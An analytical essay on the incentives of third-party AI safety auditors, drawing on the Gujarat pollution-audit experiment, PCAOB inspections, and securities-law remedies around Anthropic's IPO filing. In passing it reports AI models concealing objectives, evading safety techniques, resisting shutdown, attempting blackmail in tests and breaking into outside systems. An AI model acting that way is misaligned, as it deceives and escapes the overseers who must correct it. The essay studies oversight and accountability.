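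*d* × *L* > *K*

where *d* is the chance that someone exposes a false clean report, *L* is what the checker would then lose, and *K* is what the checker gains from the client by writing it. *L* includes other clients, damages and any license. *K* is mostly future work, plus whatever the checker saves by skipping tests whose results it doesn't intend to report.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, for a total of $2.5 million. If an honest bad report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 60 percentage points, the expected loss from honesty, *K*, is $1.5 million. A false report would cost the firm $10 million if exposed, but the chance of exposure is only 5%, so the expected loss is $500,000. The firm therefore expects to be $1 million better off if it reports falsely.

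If an inspector redoes 20% of audits and recognizes a false report half the time, *d* rises from 5% to 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). Random assignment lowers *K*, because the developer cannot dismiss the auditor or reward it with another year's contract. The table assumes that an assigned auditor still hopes for $200,000 of other work from the developer.

| Arrangement | Expected loss (*d* × *L*) | Gain from a false report (*K*) | Does honesty pay? |
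|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no rechecks | $500,000 | $1.5 million | No |
| Developer chooses, 20% rechecked | $1.45 million | $1.5 million | Not quite |
| Random assignment, no rechecks | $500,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment, 20% rechecked | $1.45 million | $200,000 | Yes |

Random assignment seems sufficient here only because the developer offers the auditor such small side payments. In the earlier example, a developer gained about $960,000 in sales by hiding a result that would have delayed a model for a week. If it offered a randomly assigned auditor a consulting contract worth that much, the auditor would do better to accept if no audits were rechecked, but to refuse if 20% were.

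The inequality leaves out bias the auditor doesn't notice, such as the sympathy that can grow from working alongside a company's staff. A larger penalty won't correct a judgment the auditor believes is right.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's state environmental regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

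Under a scheme that the state's High Court introduced in 1996, heavily polluting plants hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had respectable safeguards: audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But plants under the ordinary system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

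The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers picked about half of them (233) at random for a new system with four features:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
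- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of these plants too.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The misreporting was especially crude for particulates from boilers, where auditors put 7% of plants over the limit and the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. The colleges found 19% in that range.

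The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, since honest reports changed a plant's behavior where a severe penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than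 ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% over it.

The researchers tested the four features as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

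### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat design depended on a cheap second measurement. A technician could measure the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument, and a large average gap between the two sets of readings over many visits was good evidence against the auditor.

A second team can check some claims about AI models by rerunning the evaluation, if the developer has kept the model version, test code and settings. For example, it can test whether a model really fails 498 out of 500 trials. A rerun takes computing time and exposes the developer's secrets to more people, but it produces a number to compare with the original result.

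Much of what an Illinois auditor must assess cannot be remeasured, such as whether a safety review took place last March or whether an episode demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A rechecker can only read the same records and form a second opinion, and two honest experts may disagree. Unreported incidents are even harder to check, because a rechecker who draws a second small sample of alerts will probably miss them too.

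Gujarat also had many more audits than frontier AI would. In the first year 42 audit firms took part, and over two years they filed more than 13,000 readings. There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers to audit. An inspector with one or two rechecks per auditor couldn't calculate a fair accuracy bonus, because a single disputed judgment would decide the amount.

The payment rules are easier to apply to AI. An outside body can set an AI auditor's fee in advance, pay it from a common fund and make sure it covers the work. An unusually cheap audit should raise suspicion in either industry. Unannounced rechecks also make sense for AI, since a developer that knows the date of an audit can tidy its records beforehand, just as a plant can run its filters only for that day.

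Honest AI audits may still change little if they lead only to the small fines in the state laws.

### Inspecting the auditors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges choose and pay their own auditors, but a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors' work. Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), it inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits.

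Inspectors choose which audits to review, mostly those where they think an error is most likely, and the firm can't influence the choice. They interview the auditor's staff and read the working papers on difficult areas such as revenue. If they still suspect a deficiency, they put it in writing and the firm may respond. The most serious findings concern audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

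The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a finding. The rates for all firms from 2020 to 2022 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*. The 2025 figure for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) comes from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
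|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | |
| 2021 | 34% | |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% (estimate) | 20% |
| 2025 | | 8% |

Other firms did much worse in 2025, with rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. In a separate program, inspectors found faults in 66% of audits of brokerage firms, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

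These rates show that professional auditors often sign opinions they can't support, even though they have detailed standards and could be inspected in any year. The rates don't show that the auditors lied, because a careless auditor and one protecting a client can leave the same gap in the working papers.

An audit can also be deficient even when the client's accounts are correct. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), three of 64 audits had serious deficiencies, but inspectors identified no incorrect audit opinions. Inspectors often can't tell whether accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures but not the client's books. If inspectors of AI auditors had the same restriction, they could discover that nobody had looked at the security alerts, but not what the alerts contained.

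The rates also don't measure how many of a firm's audits are deficient overall, because inspectors mostly choose audits they think are likely to have problems. They picked only 12 of the 64 Deloitte audits at random and found no serious deficiency in any of them. But even if 22% of all Deloitte's audits had such deficiencies, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

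Comparisons between years are risky too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the fall from 20% to 8%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also contest draft findings in private. The PCAOB dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025, but the 2026 dates spanned nine weeks, which might mean that some firms had contested their findings, though the post acknowledges that this is speculation. It puts the odds that chance alone produced the drop at 1 in 14,000, but the PCAOB warns that its mix of audits changes from year to year, so a different selection could account for some of the drop.

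The public can't tell from the published rates whether the audits got better or the inspector got weaker. The US, unlike Gujarat, has no comparison group of similar firms that were not inspected.

### Remedies for AI audits

Having a public body assign auditors would reduce *K* most directly, but current American proposals mostly avoid it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers retain licensed "independent verification organizations". Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically still select and pay these verifiers. It argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. A license gives the verifier more to lose, which raises *L*. But Connecticut's certificates would also help companies in court, which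 makes a clean certificate more valuable to the developer and could raise *K* too.

The main objection to having an agency assign auditors is that there are too few of them. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organizations specializing in frontier AI safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, so the six people Apollo is assigning to OpenAI would have been about a third of its staff. If only three organizations can do a certain audit, and one has a conflict of interest, a random draw can only choose between the other two. An agency might also assign a team that lacks the right expertise, or one that the developer has good reason not to trust with its secrets. It could let developers strike names from a list, but with only three names, that would come close to letting them choose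 their own auditor.

Pooled fees would remove the developer's control over payment. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources, including a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and payments from business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't recommend one yet because there is little evidence on which works. Raising enough money shouldn't be a problem, since a levy of 0.01% on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $2 million a year. Setting the auditors' fee is harder. If it is too low, they will cut corners, and if it is generous, there will be no paying client to object to padding. An industry body that ran the fund could also favor lenient auditors.

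Rotation shortens the relationship that the auditor is trying to protect. With a three-year limit, the audit firm in the earlier example has two years left after its first report, so *K* falls from $1.5 million to $600,000, which is still more than the $500,000 the firm expects to lose through exposure. Gujarat also had a three-year limit, but plants could look for another lenient auditor. A single three-year term that the developer can neither cut short nor renew would be better, though a lenient auditor could still hope to attract other developers. Duflo and colleagues think assignments longer than a year may suit complex clients, because an auditor needs time to learn how they work. But there are so few qualified organizations that AI developers could soon run out of new ones.

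Individual auditors who hope to work for the developer have a *K* of their own. Someone who expects to earn $300,000 a year more at an AI company has a strong reason not to annoy it, whatever the rules on the audit firm's fee. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and audit jobs in either direction. The objection is that auditors and developers recruit from the same small group, so a long ban would keep out people who know how these companies work. A 12-month ban would only postpone the higher salary.

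Illinois sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, so lawmakers could raise *L* by making auditors liable. This works well against a large accounting firm, but a nonprofit with $3 million in assets can't pay $10 million in damages, and fear of a lawsuit might make it stop auditing or hedge every conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing if the auditor follows established best practices. This would protect auditors who make honest mistakes, but a court would need agreed practices to judge the work against, and AI auditing has few.

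The same proposal includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation. Desai also wants independent reviews of assessors' quality. Inspection raises *d* and still lets developers choose their auditors, so companies may accept it more readily than assignment. But inspectors would have to come from the same few hundred specialists. A threat to revoke accreditation is also hard to believe when a developer would have nobody else to hire. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but auditors there still fabricated readings.

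### The case for letting developers choose

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that auditors need to protect their reputations, because a firm's approval is worth nothing to the developer if customers and officials know that it approves everything. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in markets with only a few firms, and they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But they add that reporting in very concentrated US markets hasn't been reliably honest without regulation. Concern for reputation also didn't keep credit-rating agencies' ratings reliable before 2008.

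Concern for its reputation keeps an auditor honest only if readers can eventually tell a good report from a bad one. Unlike someone who buys a faulty car, a reader of a clean AI audit may never learn that the auditor overlooked an incident, so *d* stays low. *L* may be low too, because a specialist can have very few clients. If the audit firm in the example had only one other contract, worth $2.5 million, a 5% chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of $125,000.

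Nonprofit assessors may care more about their standing than this calculation suggests. Apollo's head of research publicly complained that OpenAI was interpreting Apollo's assignment too narrowly while the work was still under way, which a captured assessor would not do. But a nonprofit that takes no fee can still fear losing access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that could jeopardize their work on future models, and pooling fees does not address that risk.

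The better argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that they may cooperate more with assessors they trust. A developer may show such assessors unfinished models, answer their questions the same day and point out the alert that worried its own engineers. A statute can't make staff helpful, so an auditor imposed by the state may get only what the law requires, after lawyers have reviewed it.

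This is a good reason to let developers pick partners for exploratory research, where the aim is to find problems nobody has thought of, but a weaker reason to let them pick the auditor who certifies their compliance. That auditor's opinion is for outsiders, who need to know that the developer couldn't have replaced the auditor with someone more agreeable.

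## Shareholders and securities law

Shareholders can lose money if a developer's problems go unreported, and auditors and assessors have a reason to stay silent because reporting problems can lose them work. A shareholder who overpaid because of a developer's false safety claim may be able to sue under federal securities law, which bans companies from misleading people who buy or sell their shares. The state safety laws don't give shareholders a right to sue.

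A false statement can lead to a securities fraud claim even if it wasn't written for investors. SolarWinds, a software company, said in a security statement on its website that it used strong passwords and access controls. After hackers used its software to break into its customers' systems, the SEC sued it for fraud in 2023. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 but let the claims about the website statement proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. AI developers also publish their safety frameworks on their websites, and a court could treat them the same way.

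An investor's rights depend on how they bought the shares.

| | Buyer of private shares | Buyer in an IPO | Buyer of listed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | Purchase contract; Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
| Must someone have meant to mislead? | Yes under Rule 10b-5; often not under a contract | No | Yes, or have been reckless |
| Must the buyer have relied on the statement? | Usually, and must prove it | Usually not | Courts presume it if the market is efficient |
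| Which loss counts | Whatever the contract provides, or the loss the falsehood caused | Fall below the offer price | Loss caused by the falsehood, once the truth comes out |

A large private investor can ask the developer to state in the purchase contract that it has filed every incident report it owes. If this statement, called a representation, is false, the investor may have a claim without proving that anyone lied. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought a further $26 billion of its shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Section 11 doesn't cover private placements, so these companies would have to rely on their contracts and Rule 10b-5.

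People who merely kept their shares cannot sue for damages under Rule 10b-5, even if they would have sold on learning the truth. The Supreme Court limited such suits to buyers and sellers in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975).

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. They cost $83 each in the initial public offering (IPO), which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, and first traded at $111.50. In *SEC Form 4*, Rao (2026), the company's chief financial officer, reported selling shares at about $90 to $92 on November 27.

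Before an IPO, a company must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The statement includes the prospectus for buyers. Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Some of the warnings affect how far anyone can trust a safety disclosure. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that its models increasingly do its safety research, which misaligned behavior could undermine. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that new models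 might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. Anthropic added that insurers might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe.

Third parties can use these admissions to check Anthropic's transparency reports. If the company reports that tests found no deception in a new model, an auditor can cite the S-1 and ask how the testers ruled out the possibility that the model was hiding its deception.

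But thezvi complains that Anthropic's SEC filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage, which begins "Concerns have been raised". This statement is true if anyone has ever raised a concern, so it commits Anthropic to very little. Anthropic's own estimate of the risk would give investors more information and be easier to challenge later.

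SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes the AI developer xAI, went public in June. Risk factors filled 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing, according to Boston 25 News. That is at most 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's filing, even though SpaceX also has to disclose the risks of its rocket business. But page counts are poor evidence of candor because long lists of warnings protect a company against lawsuits. Whether a filing names actual incidents is more useful evidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do.

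A developer could also be fined under SB 53 for making a false statement about catastrophic risk in a prospectus or for breaching its own framework. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. An investor could mistake one for the other, but breaking the voluntary policy would not in itself breach the duty to follow the statutory framework.

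### What IPO buyers can claim

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets IPO buyers sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them.

The company is liable even if it didn't know the statement was false. This matters for AI developers because they can be unaware of their own incidents, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If a developer stated in its prospectus that its models had never broken into an outside system, and one had, IPO buyers could recover their losses from the company even if its managers didn't know about the break-in. Under SB 53, those managers could argue that they had made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

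Stating a claim as an opinion reduces this liability. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it. A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are effective" without ever having tested them could be liable, because investors would expect the belief to rest on some testing.

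The offer price also limits what buyers can recover. For someone who sells before suing, damages are calculated as the price paid or the offer price, whichever is lower, minus the sale price. The table applies this formula to Anthropic, using a hypothetical price of $63 after a scandal.

| Buyer | Sale price | Actual result per share | Loss that counts under Section 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in the IPO at $83 | $91 | $8 gain | None |
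| Bought in the first trade at $111.50 | $91 | $20.50 loss | None |
| Bought in the IPO at $83 | $63 | $20 loss | $20 |
| Bought in the first trade at $111.50 | $63 | $48.50 loss | $20 |

If all 980 million IPO shares lost $20 each, the maximum claim would be $19.6 billion. The company could reduce it by proving that part of the price drop had other causes.

People who buy on the exchange have a further problem under Section 11, which covers only shares registered under the misleading document, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so a person who buys through a broker usually can't show whether a share came from the IPO or from an employee. People who received shares directly in the IPO can show where they came from, and this group includes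 ordinary investors. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for them.

### What underwriters check

Underwriters are the banks that sell an IPO to investors. Anthropic used 22, led by firms including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026). IPO buyers can sue underwriters as well as the company, but under the due diligence defense, a bank is not liable if it made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the registration statement.

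Banks have a reason to look for evidence the developer hasn't published. They can largely rely on the accountants for audited accounts, but they have no equivalent expert for safety claims unless the company names one who agrees to take responsibility for them. Otherwise, the banks have to investigate for themselves. A careful bank would ask for the incident tracker, board papers on safety, letters from regulators and copies of the developer's confidential filings in California. It could then compare the tracker with the filings, which no outsider can do.

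An underwriter's potential liability is much larger than its fee. Suppose one bank sold $8.1 billion of shares, about a tenth of Anthropic's offering, for a fee of 1%. It would earn about $81 million, but its liability under Section 11 would normally be capped at $8.1 billion. A 1% chance of paying the maximum would cancel out the fee. But companies usually promise to reimburse their underwriters for such losses, which makes the banks less careful as long as the company looks able to pay.

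Bankers and their lawyers also lack the expertise to judge a safety evaluation. They can notice that an incident is missing from a list, but probably not that a test of a model's ability to help build biological weapons was too easy. Their main response to a problem is to have the company change the prospectus, and they have little reason to look again after the sale. The public sees their working papers only if a lawsuit brings them out.

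The SEC also reviews the prospectus but doesn't vouch for it, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states. SEC staff may ask a company to support its claims or expand its risk warnings, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Anthropic submitted five confidential amendments before the public version. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted new text on AI safety in the November 2 amendment. Outsiders can compare the versions line by line, but a change may reflect a new event or a lawyer's revision rather than an SEC question. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence with the company at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, which would show whether the SEC prompted some of these changes.

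### Suing over listed shares

Most investors who buy on an exchange have to use Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. Suppose a developer states in a transparency report that its new model failed every test for help with biological weapons, when it had in fact passed one. A buyer who sues for damages has to establish five things:

- *Falsity.* The statement was untrue, or a half-truth that misled people. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of the rule that bans misleading statements, so a company that says nothing at all about an incident may be safe.
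- *Materiality.* A reasonable investor would have considered the true result important.
- *Intent.* Someone at the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.
- *Reliance.* The buyer depended on the statement. In an efficient market, courts presume that the share price reflected it, so buyers don't have to have read the report.
- *Loss.* The falsehood caused the buyer's loss. Usually this means that the price fell when the truth came out.

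Intent is often the hardest element to prove. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the facts in the complaint must make fraud at least as likely as any innocent explanation. Investors normally have to meet this test before they can make the company hand over documents, so they depend on leaks, news stories, former employees and official investigations. Securities suits are much more useful for punishing misreporting that others have found than for finding it. But if the case survives the first stage, the investors' lawyers can demand emails and question executives under oath, powers that none of the embedded assessors at OpenAI have.

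Advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Because that allegation concerns what the companies built rather than what they told people who traded their shares, it is not a securities claim.

Listing also brings new reporting duties, one of which fills a gap in the state laws. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. A listed developer would probably have to tell investors if hackers copied a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt and California required no report. The rule fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because it covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. If a developer's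 model broke into somebody else's servers, the developer might not have to report it.

### Small chances of enormous losses

An AI disaster may never happen, so judges can't ask simply whether it would matter to investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude. As a rough guide, an investor can multiply them:

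expected loss = probability × loss if the event happens

If a $1.1 trillion developer hid a test result that implied a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company, the expected loss to shareholders would be $1.1 billion. If it also hid a 20% chance of losing a customer, which would cut the share price by 5%, the expected loss from that would be $11 billion. That is ten times as much, so investors have more reason to care about the customer.

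The public would rank these differently. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however many people a catastrophe kills, so they have no financial reason to count harm beyond the value of the company. thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic's debt, which would perform the same as its stock if AI killed everyone. The materiality test therefore works best for safety failures that would hurt the business well before they became catastrophic, such as one that forced the company to withdraw its main product.

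Courts don't apply the multiplication mechanically or set a minimum percentage. A hidden 0.1% risk could still be material if it showed that a company known for caution had been careless, because customers might leave over the carelessness alone.

### Risks that have already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something *could* happen when it already has. The leading cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

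In 2018 Google found a software bug that had exposed private data on its social network Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue, reasoning that warnings that describe risks as hypothetical can mislead people if some of those risks have already come true. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

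Facebook had warned in 2017 that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet harmed its business, but the court in *In re Facebook* (2023) held that this didn't matter because the company had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding it. Both rulings concerned whether the cases could go ahead, not whether the companies had committed fraud. Other appeals courts may be less strict, and the Sixth Circuit has doubted that a warning about the future can mislead investors about the present.

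Anthropic seems to have drafted parts of its S-1 with these cases in mind. ABC News quotes its admission that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop dangerous weapons. Anthropic says its models had broken into three organizations during tests, and Vedomosti reports that its list of risks mentions models entering outsiders' systems.

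Other warnings are more open to challenge. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* quotes the company's warning that models could resist shutdown or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had already reported that the model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of one test. A plaintiff could argue that the warning presented as hypothetical a risk that had already materialized. Anthropic would answer that the scenario was artificial, that the warning concerned real use and that it had published the result itself. That answer is probably good enough, since investors can hardly claim that Anthropic hid a result it had published. But the Facebook case shows that publicity isn't a complete defense, because a newspaper had written about Cambridge Analytica more than a year before that company's warning.

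Anthropic also warned that safeguards "may fail to operate as intended". A plaintiff might challenge this warning by citing the episode described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The claim would depend on whether Anthropic had left the filters off by mistake, whether it knew before the S-1 took effect and whether leaving the episode out mattered to the share price. Anthropic could correct the S-1 until it took effect, and it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, two days before trading began.

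The Next Web also reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models because of "recent incident disclosures", though the company said its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". A low rating is consistent with the S-1's warning of catastrophe, since an unlikely event can still be catastrophic. If the company had told regulators that a risk was rising and investors that it was falling, that contradiction would be worth pursuing.

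### Vague promises and forecasts

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident they are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes his vow not to bend to business or political pressure.

An investor would struggle to sue over this. Courts usually treat such assurances as puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, because "pace" has no precise meaning. If Anthropic released a model after a hurried review, it could still say it had been confident. A statement that two outside teams tested each model before release would be easy to check and, if false, much easier to sue over.

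According to thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own and thinks most of the necessary steps must apply to the whole industry. Amodei's promise doesn't necessarily conflict with that, because a company can delay its own unsafe model without committing to slow down whenever the industry should. An investor who took the promise to mean Anthropic would fall behind competitors for the sake of safety may have misread it.

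Even when a court doesn't dismiss a claim over a general assurance, the assurance's vagueness can defeat a class action. Goldman Sachs had told investors that integrity and honesty were at the heart of its business, and shareholders sued after news of its conflicts of interest drove its share price down. In 2021 the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic such statements are when deciding whether they affected the share price. The appeals court ended the class action in 2023. Shareholders who sue over a slogan like "safety is our priority" after a specific scandal can expect the company to make the same argument.

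Since 1995, a federal safe harbor has shielded listed companies from private suits over forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings. For example, a developer might predict that its next model will meet its safety targets and list the reasons it might not. The safe harbor doesn't cover statements about the present, such as "our monitoring catches every sabotage attempt".

Congress excluded IPOs from the safe harbor, so Anthropic can't use it for forecasts in its S-1. Amodei made his promise on the first day of trading, so a plaintiff could argue that it was also part of the IPO. The exclusion matters less because judges had already developed a similar protection for forecasts with specific warnings, which still applies to IPOs. That protection may be one reason the S-1 includes 93 pages of risks.

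### What shareholders can demand

Shareholders can also ask for information before anyone sues. In a private company, a large investor can negotiate regular reports, inspection rights or a board seat, and could insist on being told about every critical safety incident. These rights usually end when the company goes public, and listed companies generally may not give important information to selected investors unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. Sharing confidential information with the largest shareholders may also be awkward, because some are competitors. Google has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and builds competing models.

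Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law lets any shareholder inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing needs some evidence of it. Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, and it now mainly covers formal records such as board minutes and papers that directors received. A shareholder could learn whether the board had discussed an incident, but probably couldn't read the engineers' messages about it.

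Board records can still be powerful evidence. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders used internal documents to argue that the directors had no proper system for overseeing airplane safety. The case settled for $237.5 million in 2021. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf.

Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote, such as one asking the board to hire an outside auditor for the company's safety disclosures. Under the thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, someone with $25,000 of shares must have held them for a year before submitting one, so a person who bought in Anthropic's IPO would have to wait until November 2027. Most proposals are only advisory, and a company can try to exclude one by arguing that it concerns ordinary business.

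At Anthropic, the founders would decide the result anyway.

| Share class | Who holds it | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Class F | The seven founders, through a single share | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company | Elects four of seven directors |
| Class A | Public investors, employees and founders | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9% |
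| Class N | Mainly business partners | Almost no votes |

If the founders opposed an outside audit and every other voting shareholder backed it, the proposal would lose 50.1% to 49.9%. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports the company's warning that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. A proposal can still embarrass a board even if it loses. One that received 30% of all votes would have won about 60% of the votes that Class F doesn't control.

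Founder control can make honest disclosure easier, because managers whom shareholders can't remove have less to fear from publishing bad news or delaying a model. The trust could also press for better reporting, although thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. But outside investors can't force the founders or trustees to use their independence well.

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders can also sue over that balance if they own enough shares. In a private company, they need 2% of the shares, which would be worth $22 billion at a valuation of $1.1 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Such a suit would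 be hard to win, since the law protects directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

### Is a $10 billion loss a deterrent?

A 1% fall in the share price of a $1 trillion company reduces its market value by $10 billion. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, one ten-thousandth of that. Anthropic's founders each held between 232 and 245 million shares, according to Vedomosti, so a 1% fall from the offer price would cost each of them about $200 million. This gap is a reason to think the stock market deters misreporting far better than the safety laws do, but it is not proof.

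The comparison is misleading because most of the $10 billion would never become damages. Suppose a tenth of the shares belong to people who bought after the false statement and still held them when the truth came out. Those shareholders lose $1 billion. If the case settles for a tenth of that, the company pays $100 million. This is still a hundred times California's maximum fine, but Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay without much trouble.

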